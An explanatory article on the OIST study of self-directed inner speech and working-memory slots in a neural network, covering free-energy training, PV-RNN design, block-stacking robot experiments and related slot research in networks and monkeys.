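# The OIST study of inner speech and working memory in AI learning

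## What did the OIST researchers report, and what does a reader need to know first?

In the OIST study of inner speech, Jeffrey Queißer and Jun Tani of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), a graduate university in southern Japan, used a computer simulation to study learning. They trained a small neural network on pattern tasks and found that it did better on material absent from its training when it had several separate short-term memory stores. Its performance improved again when the training also taught it to produce language directed at itself, particularly when it had to handle several tasks at once or complete one with many steps.

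Tani heads OIST's Cognitive Neurorobotics Research Unit, where Queißer, the first author, is a staff scientist. Their article, *Working Memory and Self-Directed Inner Speech Enhance Multitask Generalization in Active Inference*, appeared online in the journal *Neural Computation* on 22 December 2025, according to SciTechDaily's *Letting AI Talk to Itself Made It Much Smarter* (2026). It is in volume 38, number 1, pages 28 to 70. Most people who have heard of the work probably learned of it through OIST's press release of 27 January 2026, *AI learns better when it talks to itself*, which reports improvements but gives no figures for their size.

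The unit builds neural networks, and often runs them on robots, to model how thinking develops. Its other 2025 articles include one on robots that learn language and action together and one on a network that drifts between focus and mind-wandering. The inner-speech study is part of the same programme, so the researchers wanted both to make a machine learn better and to learn something about how people learn.

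The study ran entirely in simulation, with no physical robot and no language model of the kind behind chatbots. Cohen's *AI systems learn better when trained with inner speech like humans*, a news report that reproduces some of the article's figures, describes a stack of recurrent network layers joined to several memory modules. The network processed patterns that unfold over time, with language as a second stream of signals alongside them. The self-directed part of that language had no recipient and served only to guide the network's own next steps.

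### Inner speech and private speech

In people, inner speech is silent talk in the head, such as thinking "milk, eggs, cat food" while walking through a supermarket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) describes it as tied to a natural language, such as English or Japanese, and often observable by introspection. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is literally silent speech or only a mental image of speech.

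Private speech is the audible version of inner speech. A four-year-old who mutters "this one goes here, no, the blue one" over a jigsaw is using it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described the habit in 1923 and called it egocentric speech. In the 1930s the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky made it part of a theory of development. Vygotsky thought that language starts out between people, as when a parent says "try the corners first" and the child tries the corners. Later the child uses similar words to direct themselves, first aloud while working alone on a puzzle, and eventually in silent thought.

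On this account, inner speech keeps some of the back-and-forth of the conversations it came from. It is also shorter than ordinary speech, so a word or two may stand for a whole sentence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this shortening condensation. Vygotsky's account of how inner speech develops remains influential, though at least one philosopher, Daniel Gregory, has questioned the evidence for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research shows that self-talk helps adults plan and switch between tasks but isn't essential to either.

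The OIST researchers use the term more narrowly, to mean language outputs that the network produces for its own use while doing a task. Neither part of the philosophers' description applies easily to the network, because it had not learned English or Japanese as a person does, and nothing in the experiment depends on whether it can observe itself. In both cases, though, the language acts on whoever or whatever produced it. The researchers' informal word, "mumbling", is arguably closer to the child at the jigsaw than to the silent shopper, since an experimenter can read the network's utterances from its output.

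The OIST researchers were also not the first to try something like inner speech in a machine. In 2022 work cited by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Chen Yan and colleagues used "intra-agent speech" to let artificial agents answer questions about an object they had never dealt with directly. The OIST study differs in combining self-directed language with a particular design of working memory.

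### Working memory

Working memory is the ability to hold information for a short time and use it. To add 47 and 38 mentally, a person adds seven and eight to get fifteen, then has to remember the five and the carried one while adding the tens. Forgetting the one gives 75 instead of 85. Long-term memory is a different ability, so someone who can recall last summer's holiday in detail may still forget the one.

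In 1974, the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch published the best-known model of human working memory. It has a central executive, which directs the work, and two stores that hold material for it. *The Role of Inner Speech in Executive Functioning Tasks* calls them the visuospatial sketchpad, which holds images and locations, and the phonological loop, where many psychologists place inner speech.

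The loop holds a short run of words or digits just long enough for a person to recite it silently, which refreshes it so that it can be recited again. People keep a phone number in mind this way between reading it and dialling it. *The role of consciousness in the phonological loop* (Buchsbaum, 2013) describes the experience as an exchange between an "inner voice" that speaks the words and an "inner ear" that hears them.

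In this model, inner speech is part of working memory, because talking to oneself is one way a person remembers things for a few seconds. The philosopher Wade Munroe goes further, arguing that self-talk is a necessary part of reasoning such as mental arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument with the example of someone who recites "six" while working on another column. If the loop can store only sounds, that person has stored the sound of the word and not the number, and must interpret the sound again as the number six to use it. The argument is about people and depends on Baddeley's model being right about what the loop can hold, but it shows why a researcher might want to study inner speech and working memory in one system.

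The OIST network has memory slots, or memory modules, which the press release calls "temporary containers for pieces of information". The network can write to and read from each one. The slots correspond only loosely to the two stores in Baddeley and Hitch's model, because those stores specialise in different kinds of material, while a slot is just a place to hold information.

### Recurrent networks and supervised training

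A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. Numbers go in, the units combine them according to the weights, and other numbers come out. In a recurrent neural network the state of the units at each moment depends on the new input and also on their state the moment before. In symbols,

h(t) = f( h(t−1), x(t) ),

where x(t) is the input at time t, h(t) is the state of the network at that time, and f is the rule that the weights fix. Because h(t−1) itself depended on h(t−2), and so on back to the start, the present state carries some trace of everything that has come in so far. Listening to a tune is a fair everyday parallel. The same note can sound like an ending or like a mistake, depending on the notes before it.

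A recurrent network therefore has a kind of memory even without memory slots. But it must use this one state to keep track of which items came in, what it is supposed to be doing with them, and how far it has got. *Self-Organized Multi-Level Working Memories Facilitate Predictive Coding Based Action Panning* (Queisser, 2023), the final report on a Japanese research grant by the same Queißer under another spelling, lists the practical consequences. Recurrent networks store the patterns they have met as attractors, which are states that the network moves towards from anywhere nearby, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Attractors take a long time to learn, and carrying knowledge across long stretches of time is difficult. The most serious problem here is that the network's predictions tend to drift back to patterns it has already seen.

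Queißer and Tani used supervised training, in which a network learns from examples paired with correct answers. A program measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next output closer. In the OIST study, training minimised free energy, which is roughly the prediction error plus a penalty for departing from prior expectations.

The researchers taught the network to talk to itself by including self-mumbling targets in its training data. These targets train it to do so a set number of times during a task. The network did not discover for itself that mumbling was useful. The finding is that a network trained with these targets did better than one trained without them. Queißer's main point in the release is that the training data "teaches our system to talk to itself", and that learning therefore depends on the interactions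 built into training as well as on the network's design.

### An operation for items never met

A person who can reverse the list "A, B, C" can just as easily reverse "turnip, violin, Tuesday" without ever having practised it. Queißer, Tani and their colleagues have worked for several years on building a network that can reverse the second list after practising only on the first.

A network can get the first list right in two ways. One is to memorise it by storing the question with its answer. A network that learns this way may score perfectly on its training examples and fail on everything else. The number of examples it would need also grows quickly with the length of the list, reaching 100,000 for lists of five digits. The other way is to learn the operation. For a list of n items, the item in position i of the answer is the item in position n + 1 − i of the original. This rule depends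 only on position, so it works for digits, vegetables and days of the week, and for lists longer than any in the training set.

Generalisation is good performance on patterns, lengths or task combinations that were absent from training. For example, a child who has learned to multiply can work out 13 × 14, but one who has only memorised the times table gets stuck. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Emergence of Content-Agnostic Information Processing by a Robot Using Active Inference*, Queißer, Jung and colleagues (2021) contrast generalisation with a video recorder, which keeps exact copies of past events and extracts nothing from them. They note that people can pick up a mug of a shape and colour they have never seen, and can picture themselves doing it beforehand, after what seems very limited practice with mugs.

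The laboratory wants networks to have an ability it calls content-agnostic processing, which means applying a learned operation, such as reversing an order, whatever the items are. OIST's press release describes this loosely, almost as generalisation itself. The 2021 paper defines it more strictly, and the stricter sense is the useful one. Generalisation is how well a system scores on new material, and content-agnostic processing is only one possible explanation of a good score. A network that has practised on light grey and dark grey blocks may handle a mid-grey one simply because it resembles the old ones. That counts as generalisation, but the network may have no operation that it could apply to a striped block. To show content-agnostic processing, researchers need to test the network on items that are unlike the training items in the respect that matters, and preferably also examine how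 it gets its answers.

Ordinary recurrent networks do badly on tests of that sort. When Queisser and co-workers gave earlier models objects that were not in their training data, the models' predictions gradually turned the new object into a familiar one, because attractors pulled the predictions toward learned patterns. The networks had learned each movement only in combination with a particular block, so they could not represent the movement alone.

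To fix this, the group proposed keeping the two apart. One part of the system holds the items and another learns what to do to them, so that the instruction "rotate" or "reverse" stays the same when the items change. To reverse a list, for example, a network has to store the items without altering them and keep track of how many there are and which one comes next. Storing the items is a job for memory, while keeping track of them is close to counting, which children commonly do aloud.

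By 2023, according to Queisser, the group had begun to extend the idea beyond images to language and proprioception, the sense of where one's own limbs are. Their results, then unpublished, gave some evidence that a certain way of connecting working memory to the network helped with repetition and counting tasks. The article in *Neural Computation* covers the same combination of movement, language and memory, and adds self-talk.

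## How does a neural network learn and act by minimising free energy?

Training in the OIST study minimised free energy (prediction error plus a penalty), and the trained network used the same quantity to carry out its tasks. According to Cohen, the researchers had the network perform these tasks by active inference. Active inference means choosing actions by inferring which ones would bring about a specified outcome, and it uses the same free energy as perception.

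The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed free energy as the basis of a general theory of the brain. *Towards hybrid primary intersubjectivity* (Chame, Ahmadi and Tani, 2020) summarises the theory for readers outside the field. A living thing has to keep its internal state within a familiar range as its surroundings change. Sensations that are very improbable under its internal model suggest that it is leaving that range, and the theory calls this improbability surprise. Free energy is never lower than surprise, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low.

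A neural network can minimise free energy by changing its predictions or by acting to make them come true. Suppose someone reaches for a mug in the dark, expecting to feel the handle, and feels only the desk. They can conclude that the mug is somewhere else, which is perception, or keep the expectation and move their hand until it meets the handle, which is active inference. On this theory, motor commands come directly from predictions of what the limbs will feel. This lets a modeller use one calculation for both perceiving and acting.

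### Random and deterministic units

PV-RNN stands for predictive-coding-inspired variational recurrent neural network. Predictive coding is the idea that the brain constantly predicts its own input and uses the errors to correct itself. "Variational" means that the network approximates a probability distribution that would be too hard to compute exactly. *A Novel Predictive-Coding-Inspired Variational RNN Model for Online Prediction and Recognition* (Ahmadi and Tani, 2018) introduced the design. Early recurrent networks in Tani's laboratory could predict only one definite next value, which is a limitation when that value depends partly on chance.

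A network might have to predict the next position of a pen that draws circles, triangles and figures-of-eight one after another. Halfway round a circle, the next position is almost certain, but when the circle closes, the pen may start any of several shapes. A good model of the pen has to make definite predictions midway through a shape and uncertain ones when the shape ends.

The PV-RNN has two kinds of hidden unit for this. The deterministic units, written d, take a value that follows exactly from the network's previous state and its current random values. The random units, written z, take a value that the network draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

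z = μ + σ × ε,

where ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When σ is close to zero, z is practically fixed. When σ is large, z varies a lot from one draw to the next. Writing the draw in this form confines the randomness to ε, so the training program can still calculate how a small change in μ or σ would affect the error. Ahmadi and Tani used about ten times as many d units as z units.

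At each moment the network has two bell curves for z. The prior is what it expects before it takes account of the data for that moment. The posterior is what it infers once the data have had their effect. A single time step runs as follows:

1. From the previous deterministic state, d(t−1), the network computes the mean and standard deviation of the prior.
2. From d(t−1) together with a set of adjustable numbers, A(t), it computes the mean and standard deviation of the posterior.
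3. It draws z(t) from the posterior. If there are no data, as when it runs ahead into the future, it draws from the prior.
4. It computes the new deterministic state d(t) from d(t−1) and z(t).
5. It turns this state into a prediction.

Unlike most networks, a PV-RNN never takes data in directly. It makes a prediction, a program compares the prediction with the data, and the error travels backwards through the network and changes the numbers in A. Ahmadi and Tani chose this design because in similar networks that feed the data straight to the deterministic units, those units can often reproduce a pattern unaided, leaving the random units with no effect. In a PV-RNN, information about a particular sequence reaches the d units only through z.

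The network also passes errors back to earlier time steps, so an error at step 20 can change A at step 12. The posterior at each step therefore reflects later events as well as earlier ones. People do something similar when they read "She walked to the bank and dipped her feet in the water", where the end of the sentence shows them what "bank" meant.

### Fast and slow layers

A PV-RNN usually has several layers that change at different speeds. Each layer has a time constant, τ, and updates its internal state h by the rule

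h(t) = (1 − 1/τ) × h(t−1) + (1/τ) × (weighted input),

where the weighted input comes from the layer's own units and from the layers directly above and below it. A squashing function (the hyperbolic tangent) then turns h into d, keeping it between −1 and 1.

At each step, the fast layer (τ = 2) keeps half of its old state, and the slow layer (τ = 8) keeps seven-eighths. After eight steps, the fast layer directly retains about 0.4% of its original state, while the slow layer retains about 34%. The fast layer can therefore follow the pen round a curve, and the slow layer can hold longer-lasting information, such as which shape the pen is drawing. Earlier work on multiple-timescale networks found this division, with the details of each movement in the fast layer and the order of the movements in the slower ones. The researchers set only the speeds, and training determines what each layer comes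 to represent.

### The free-energy formula

Oyama, Sawada and Tani (2026), in *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing*, give the laboratory's most recent statement of the objective. For a network with one layer it is

F = sum over t of [ E(t) + w × KL(t) ].

F is the free energy and t is the time step. E(t) is the prediction error, measured as the squared difference between the data and the network's output. KL(t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to the prior, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The weight w, which the laboratory calls the metaprior, sets how much the divergence contributes to F. In a network with several layers, each layer adds its own divergence.

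For two bell curves, the divergence has an exact formula:

KL = ln(σp / σq) + [ (μp − μq)² + σq² ] / (2σp²) − 1/2.

Here μp and σp are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, μq and σq are those of the posterior, and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when the two curves are identical and positive otherwise.

The formula rests on a short piece of probability theory. Ideally, training would make the observed data X as probable as possible under the model. To compute that probability exactly, the program would have to add up the contributions of every possible value of z, which isn't feasible. Ahmadi and Tani average over the posterior instead and use the fact that the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. This gives

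ln P(X) ≥ (average of ln P(X given z)) − KL.

Surprise, which is −ln P(X), cannot exceed prediction error plus divergence. This is guaranteed only if the weight w is at least 1. The laboratory often trains with values far below 1, so it minimises a weighted variant of Friston's free energy.

An example shows what w does. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the divergence is ln 2 + (0.25 + 0.25)/2 − 0.5, which is 0.693 + 0.25 − 0.5, or about 0.443. With a prediction error of 0.2, the total is about 0.204 at w = 0.01 and 0.643 at w = 1.

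To compare these totals with the alternatives, suppose that leaving the posterior equal to the prior would give an error of 0.5, and that moving it further from the prior, to a mean of 1, would reduce the error to 0.1.

| Posterior | Prediction error | Divergence | Total at w = 0.01 | Total at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (same as prior) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
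| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.443 | 0.204 | 0.643 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.818 | 0.108 | 0.918 |

At w = 0.01, the posterior that fits the data best has the lowest total, because departing from the prior adds almost nothing. At w = 1, it is the one that stays at the prior. A low w therefore encourages the network to follow the data, and a high w encourages it to keep to its expectations even when they predict badly.

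### Training, inference and planning

The same formula serves three processes, which differ in what the program may change and in what it compares the predictions with.

During training, the program adjusts the weights, which all the example sequences share, and a separate set of A values for each sequence. The weights come to hold what the sequences have in common, and each set of A values holds what is specific to its sequence. The program no longer needs those A values after training.

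When the trained network meets a new sequence, the laboratory uses a method called error regression for online inference. The weights now stay fixed, and the program starts with A at zero. It has the network reproduce a window of the recent past, measures the error and changes A to reduce free energy. It can repeat this many times before the window moves on. In one of Ahmadi and Tani's tests, the window covered 50 steps and the program revised A 30 times at every step. Oyama and colleagues used a window of 100 steps. Once a moment has dropped out of the window, its A values no longer change. The network can make a forecast by running forward from the end of the window on its prior alone.

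Error regression is slower than only feeding data through a network because each new observation triggers a round of corrections. But it lets the network adapt its hidden state to a new sequence without changing what it learned in training.

To plan, the program applies this method to future steps and compares its predictions with a goal. In Queißer and colleagues' block-stacking work, a network trained by predictive coding received a goal state and used active inference to find a sequence of movements and images leading to it. The program runs the network forward from a first guess, compares the predicted outcome with the goal, sends the error back through the predicted steps and adjusts the hidden states. It repeats this until the predicted outcome matches the goal closely enough. Since the network predicts movements along with images, the finished prediction already contains the actions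 to carry out.

The divergence also constrains planning. Without it, the program could set the hidden states to anything that produced the right final image, including states that correspond to no movement in the training data. The penalty favours plans made of transitions the network has learned, but it also makes plans that require something quite new harder to find.

The network in the new study very probably belongs to this family. The layers and training that Cohen describes fit it, a figure caption from the article refers to output "acquired through planning", and another article on OIST's list of the unit's 2025 publications has the PV-RNN in its title. But neither Cohen's report nor OIST's press release names the PV-RNN or gives a value for w, and the laboratory changes the design between studies. *Cognitive and motor compliance in intentional human-robot interaction* (Chame and Tani,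 2019), for example, describes a version without the direct connections from the random units to the output. The new network differs from Ahmadi and Tani's original at least in having memory modules and a stream of language.

### What Ahmadi and Tani found when they varied w

During training, w has a less obvious effect than in the worked example, because the prior can change as well as the posterior, and the program can reduce the divergence by moving either one towards the other. Ahmadi and Tani ran two simulations to find out what a network learns at different settings.

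In the first experiment, a simple machine produced digits in groups of three. The first digit was always 1, the second was always 0, and the third was random, with a 70% chance of being 1. An ideal learner would predict the first two with certainty and give the third a 70% chance of being 1. Ahmadi and Tani trained seven tiny networks, each with ten d units and one z unit, on ten sequences of 24 digits, using a different w for each network.

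They then measured how long a network could reproduce a training sequence, given only its starting point, before making a mistake. They also let the network produce 50,000 digits freely and measured how much the frequencies of its 12-digit strings differed from those in the training data.

| w | Average step of first mistake (of 24) | Mismatch in string frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 5.040 |
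| 0.05 | 19 | 2.276 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 0.068 |
| 0.015 | 12 | 0.120 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.148 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 1.068 |
| 0.0001 | 8 | 5.607 |

The network with the highest w was the best at copying the sequences and nearly the worst at learning the probabilities behind them. It had memorised the sequences, including the random digits. A high w strongly penalises differences between the prior and posterior, and one way to reduce the penalty is to shrink both standard deviations to almost nothing. This leaves the network with no real randomness, yet its free output still didn't repeat itself. Ahmadi and Tani found that it had developed deterministic chaos, in which tiny differences grow until the output looks random, even though no chance is involved.

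Only the divergence term trains the prior, so at the lowest w the prior barely changed from its random starting values. The network could still fit data with its posterior, but when it ran freely it had only the prior to use, and its output broke even the fixed rules about the first two digits. At w = 0.025, the standard deviation was high where the digit was random and much lower elsewhere, which shows that the network had learned which digits were random.

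The frequency measure is a limited test of generalisation because it compares the network with its own training data. The second simulation is more convincing. Ahmadi and Tani used hand-drawn circles, figures-of-eight and triangles, which varied naturally in size, speed and shape and came in a partly random order. They trained three-layer networks, with time constants of 2, 4 and 8, on 16 sequences and kept another 32 for testing. Each network was given the first half of a test sequence, revised its hidden states by error regression, and then continued the drawing on its own. A person labelled the shapes it produced.

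At w = 0.00025, the network got the next shape right in all 32 sequences, and the next three shapes right, in order, in 19. At the highest setting, 0.001, the counts were 26 and 13, and at the lowest, 0.00001, they were 26 and 3. At the lowest setting, the network reproduced the half of the drawing it had already seen more accurately than it did at the best setting, but it had learned little about what usually comes next.

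An intermediate w therefore did best on sequences that the network had never seen, though it beat the extreme values more clearly than the neighbouring ones. At w = 0.0005, the network still got three shapes right in 17 of the 32 sequences, two fewer than at the best setting. Ahmadi and Tani trained one network per setting, so that difference could easily be luck.

The best value of w was also a hundred times smaller in the second simulation than in the first. Ahmadi and Tani write that it depends on the task and the network, and that they have no good way to find it in advance. They tried a range of values and kept the best. When they let the network learn w, training did not converge. Anyone comparing two designs in this family, such as one with memory slots and one without, should check that the chosen w doesn't favour one of them.

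The value of w during training affects what a network learns. Researchers can also change w afterwards to adjust how firmly the network holds to what it has learned. Chame and Tani trained networks with w at 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 to make a robot rigid, moderate or flexible in giving way to a human partner, then used one much lower value for all of them during the interaction. Oyama and colleagues instead trained every network at 0.01 and, in two of their three tasks, switched w between 1 and 0.01 while the network was running.

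### The objection that free energy fits any behaviour

Critics of the free-energy framework object that it can be fitted to almost anything. Suppose a man walks home in the rain although a bus is waiting. A theorist can say that he had a strong prior expectation of walking, and that he minimised his free energy by walking. If he had taken the bus, the theorist could have said that he had a strong prior expectation of staying dry. For any behaviour, there is some prior that makes it the least surprising thing to do, so neither walking nor taking the bus is evidence for the framework.

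This criticism seems right about the bare principle. It is much weaker against a particular trained network, because the network gets its prior from the training data and nobody can rewrite it afterwards to suit the result. Once researchers have fixed the layers, the time constants, the data and w, the model makes predictions that can fail. For example, the formula did not guarantee that a network with an intermediate w would predict unseen drawings best.

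In Oyama and colleagues' first task, a person guided a robot's arms while the network switched between a high and a low w. The average error in reconstructing recent movement was 0.0287 at the high setting and 0.0094 at the low one. That result tests very little, because under the formula a smaller penalty leaves more room to fit the data. But the error in predicting the next movement, which the network had not yet observed, also fell, from 0.3276 to 0.1152. The excess torque, a measure of how hard the robot and the person were working against each other, fell from 6.86 to 3.57 newton metres. Neither the prediction error nor the torque is a term in the formula, and either could have risen instead.

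The test has weaknesses. It used four trained networks, and one of the researchers guided the robot. Accumulated error also triggered the switch to low w, so the high-w periods include the moments just after the person started to impose a different movement, and that timing may explain some of the difference. Oyama and colleagues set the thresholds for switching after looking at preliminary runs, and Chame and colleagues say that researchers generally choose a PV-RNN's settings by trial and error. Choosing settings this way brings back some of the flexibility that critics complain about, unless researchers fix the settings before the main test.

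A PV-RNN's successful prediction is more direct evidence about the network than about people, because the network could pass every test of this kind even if the brain works in some other way. Ahmadi and Tani write that the PV-RNN is "not a model of the brain" and makes no useful predictions about animal brains. In the neurological models that inspired it, each layer makes its own prediction and passes its error only to the layer above. The PV-RNN instead sends the error at its output back through the whole network, because that is how engineers train recurrent networks.

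## Why give a network separate memory slots?

Training minimises free energy, but researchers still have to choose the network's layout. An ordinary recurrent network holds the items and controls the task in one state, and it tends to learn an operation only for the items it practised on. The OIST researchers therefore gave their network separate memory slots.

Suppose a recurrent network without slots has been trained to reverse lists made from the digits 1 to 5. After it receives "3, 1, 4", its state is a pattern of activity that represents the whole list, and its weights turn that pattern into "4, 1, 3". The training data do not require it to process the third item the same way whatever that item is, so it may learn one way to reverse lists that end in 4 and another for lists that end in 2. If a list ends in 7, which was not in the training data, the network has learned no way to reverse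 it and will probably output a digit from 1 to 5 in place of the 7.

Now give the network numbered slots, and call the recurrent part the controller. The controller can reverse any list, up to the number of slots, in three steps:

1. When an item arrives, add one to the count and write the item to the slot with that number.
2. When the list ends, read the slot whose number equals the count.
3. Subtract one from the count and read again, until the count reaches zero.

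The reading instructions are "slot 3, slot 2, slot 1" for both "3, 1, 4" and "turnip, violin, Tuesday". The items travel from slot to output without passing through the controller's weights, so the same instructions work even for items that were absent from its training. In their 2021 block-stacking paper, Queißer and colleagues compare this to pointers in programming. A pointer holds the address of a piece of data, and a program can move pointers without reading the data.

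The separation has drawbacks. The controller has to learn to count and to use the slots, and Queißer and colleagues warn that attention and working-memory mechanisms are hard to train, because training can become unstable or settle on a poor solution. Separation also suits only some operations. Sorting numbers by size, for example, depends on their values, so the controller can't ignore the contents of its slots.

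### A robot that stacks blocks

The 2021 study is the direct predecessor of the work on inner speech. In 2019, Jung, Matsumoto and Tani had built a network that used one visual working memory to plan how a robot arm should stack coloured blocks. The network could handle blocks in new positions but not in new colours, even when their size and shape were unchanged. To address this, Queißer and colleagues added a second visual memory in the 2021 study, so that the network could learn a block's movement separately from its appearance.

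The researchers' robot arm stood at a table with three 5 cm blocks, one red, one green and one blue. They recorded 300 stacking sequences for training, based on movements they had taught the arm by guiding it by hand. Each sequence had about 100 steps, with a camera image and a set of joint angles at every step. The training data contained four of the six possible towers. The test used another 45 sequences, with new block positions and all six towers.

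The executive network, which is the system's controller, has one stack of recurrent layers for images, another for joint angles, and a layer on top that joins them. At every step it predicts the next image and joint angles and produces the signals that control attention and memory. The attention module enlarges one part of the image and shows the rest in less detail.

The first visual memory holds a picture of the whole scene. For each pixel, the executive network outputs a number g between 0 and 1, and the memory changes by the rule

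new content = (1 − g) × old content + g × predicted image.

At g = 0 the memory keeps its contents, and at g = 1 the prediction replaces them. The second memory holds a picture of only the magnified region. The executive network can also shift and stretch this picture by supplying four numbers, a shift and a scale for each of the two directions. The same four numbers work for a red block, an orange block or a block with crosses on it, because they specify where each pixel goes, not its colour.

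Unlike a PV-RNN, this network had only one random element, its starting state, which determined everything that followed. Planning therefore meant choosing a starting state. The program revised the state for 50 rounds, generating 16 possible sequences in each, and kept the state whose predicted final image came closest to the goal, after accounting for the usual penalty for departing from the prior.

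Queißer and colleagues followed the contents of both memories through one such plan. The goal was a tower with green on blue and orange on green, and orange was a colour absent from training. All of this happened in the network's predictions, before any arm moved:

1. At the start, the first memory held all the blocks as a still background. The magnified region followed the gripper.
2. Around step 16 the gripper picked up the green block, and the block's image disappeared from the first memory.
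3. By step 24 the network had copied the image into the second memory. It copied the scene as it had been five steps earlier, before the block began to fade. Preliminary tests had shown that this delay was crucial.
4. Until step 40 the executive network supplied new shifts and scales at every step. The green image moved across the second memory and changed size as the block came nearer to the camera or went further away.
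5. Around step 40 the block reached its place, and the network copied the image back into the first memory, where it became background again.
6. Between steps 72 and 88 the network handled the orange block in the same way.

### What the second memory changed

The researchers compared this network with one that had only the first memory and one that had neither. On blocks in the three familiar colours, the networks with one and two memories made similar errors, and the one without memory did significantly worse. On unfamiliar colours, the network with two memories made significantly smaller errors than the others, both in the images it predicted and in the joint angles.

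The one-memory network could get a block's colour wrong when it had to draw the block moving. In one plan, an orange block stayed orange until the gripper lifted it, because the first memory kept its picture. The executive network then had to draw the moving block itself, and the orange turned to red. The arm's planned movements were still reasonable. In another plan, a peach-coloured block turned green, and the network then got the stacking order wrong.

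In a second experiment, on textures, a simulated robot moved one block to a marked place. Training included three plain colours and two patterns. The test used cyan, yellow and pink blocks, and blocks covered in crosses or triangles.

| Measure (lower is better) | One memory | Two memories |
|---|---|---|
| Planning loss | 0.0244 | 0.0174 |
| Error in predicted images | 0.0048 | 0.0040 |
| Error in joint angles (squared degrees) | 0.95 | 0.84 |

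The second memory reduced the planning loss by 29% and the image error by 17%. Both differences were significant, but the difference in joint angles was not. In this task, the second memory clearly helped the network picture an unfamiliar block, but the evidence that it helped the network move one was much weaker. This may be because the task involved moving only one block, so a wrong texture could not lead to a wrong stacking order.

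Queißer and colleagues had two kinds of evidence that the processing was content-agnostic. The network was accurate on new colours and textures, and when they inspected its memories, they found that the orange block went through the same copying, shifting and copying back as the green one. The inspection is the stronger evidence, because orange is close to a colour the network had already learned.

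The paper's title describes content-agnostic processing as emergent, which is only partly right. The researchers built in an operation that moves pixels without regard to their colour, so any network that used it would be content-agnostic to that extent. They also encouraged its use by adding a penalty, late in training, on images that the executive network drew itself. This pushed the network towards the second memory even where its own drawing might have fitted the training data better. The network did learn when to copy a block, where to direct attention and how to move the picture, and the researchers gave it no target values for attention.

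The second memory came with the shift-and-stretch operation and the first had nothing similar, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of an extra store from the benefit of a store whose contents the network can move. The two memories also weren't slots like those in the list example, since the first could hold three blocks at once. The study is good evidence for separating an operation from the items it works on, but rather poor evidence that more stores are better.

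The study also left harder kinds of novelty for later work, such as blocks of different shapes and sizes, which the arm would have had to grasp differently. When the researchers ran the plans on the real arm in a preliminary study, it succeeded no more than half the time. They attributed the failures to the coarse camera image of 64 by 64 pixels. A one-pixel error in a block's apparent size could misplace the gripper by 5 cm, the width of a block.

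### Slots that nobody built in

Some ordinary recurrent networks develop separate storage by themselves, although their slots are harder to see than a separate memory module. For example, two units can store two items with values x and y if the first unit's activity is x + y and the second's is x − y. If x is 5 and y is 2, the activities are 7 and 3. Half their sum gives back 5, and half their difference gives back 2. Both units help store both items, but each item can change without disturbing the other. Researchers call such a combination of units a subspace, and a network with many units has room for many of them.

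In *Brain-like Slot Representation for Sequence Working Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Fusi and Stachenfeld (2025) trained standard recurrent networks to recall sequences in order. Some of the networks gave each position its own fixed subspace, and could use these slots for sequence lengths that were not in training. The others stored items in subspaces that changed over time, and they put items in the wrong order when the sequence length was new.

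Standard training therefore produces slots only sometimes, so a researcher who wants them has a reason to build them in. The result also connects slots to generalisation more directly than the robot study does, since neither type of network had an extra module. But the task was to recall sequences in order, and the new sequences differed from the training ones in length, so it did not test whether a network with slots could apply an operation to unfamiliar items.

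Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2025), in *A tale of two algorithms*, offer a theory of why slots should appear. They compare two ways to remember a sequence. The hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering events, can store a sequence by changing the connections between neurons. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can hold one in ongoing activity without changing connections. The theory shows that the two methods are mathematically related and describes the prefrontal method as a set of "activity slots", subspaces whose contents the network can control. Whittington and colleagues found that recurrent networks learn such slots on a wide range of sequence tasks.

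Evidence also comes from monkeys doing a task very close to the reversed list. In *Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex* (2024), Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed three monkeys up to three locations, one after another, on a ring of six. After a delay, the monkeys had to touch the locations in the order shown or in reverse. The researchers recorded 6,790 neurons in the frontal cortex during the task.

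Each location first appeared briefly in a subspace that all the items shared, then moved to one of three memory subspaces, for the first, second and third touch. In the forward task, it moved immediately. In the backward task, its destination depended on the length of the list. The second location went to the second subspace if a third followed, and to the first subspace if the list ended there. The monkeys apparently reversed the list before storing it, instead of storing it as shown and reading it backwards.

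The monkeys' mistakes were consistent with this account. In the backward task, 900 of 1,288 order errors were swaps between the second and third touches. The recordings showed the two items already in each other's subspaces during the delay, before the monkey touched anything.

Chen and colleagues describe the control of these movements as "agnostic to the details of represented items", which is close to the OIST laboratory's own phrase. Their evidence is narrower than that suggests, because every item was one of the same six locations and the monkeys had practised with all of them. The slots also overlapped in the tissue, unlike the separate containers of the OIST network. In one monkey, the shares of neurons contributing to each of the four subspaces add up to about 120%, so some neurons must have contributed to more than one. Bien, Zuo and Zhang (2026), in *On neural circuits of working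 memory sequence permutation*, have designed a circuit that could carry out the reordering, but they write that the brain's real mechanisms remain largely unknown.

*Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) describes networks that did memory tasks with realistic objects. These networks also formed slot-like subspaces. Plain recurrent networks kept the relevant features less separate, but this did not appear to harm their generalisation. The paper suggests that overlap may be efficient because it takes up fewer dimensions. Separation may therefore matter much more for keeping items in order than for other tasks.

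### Slots or a shared resource

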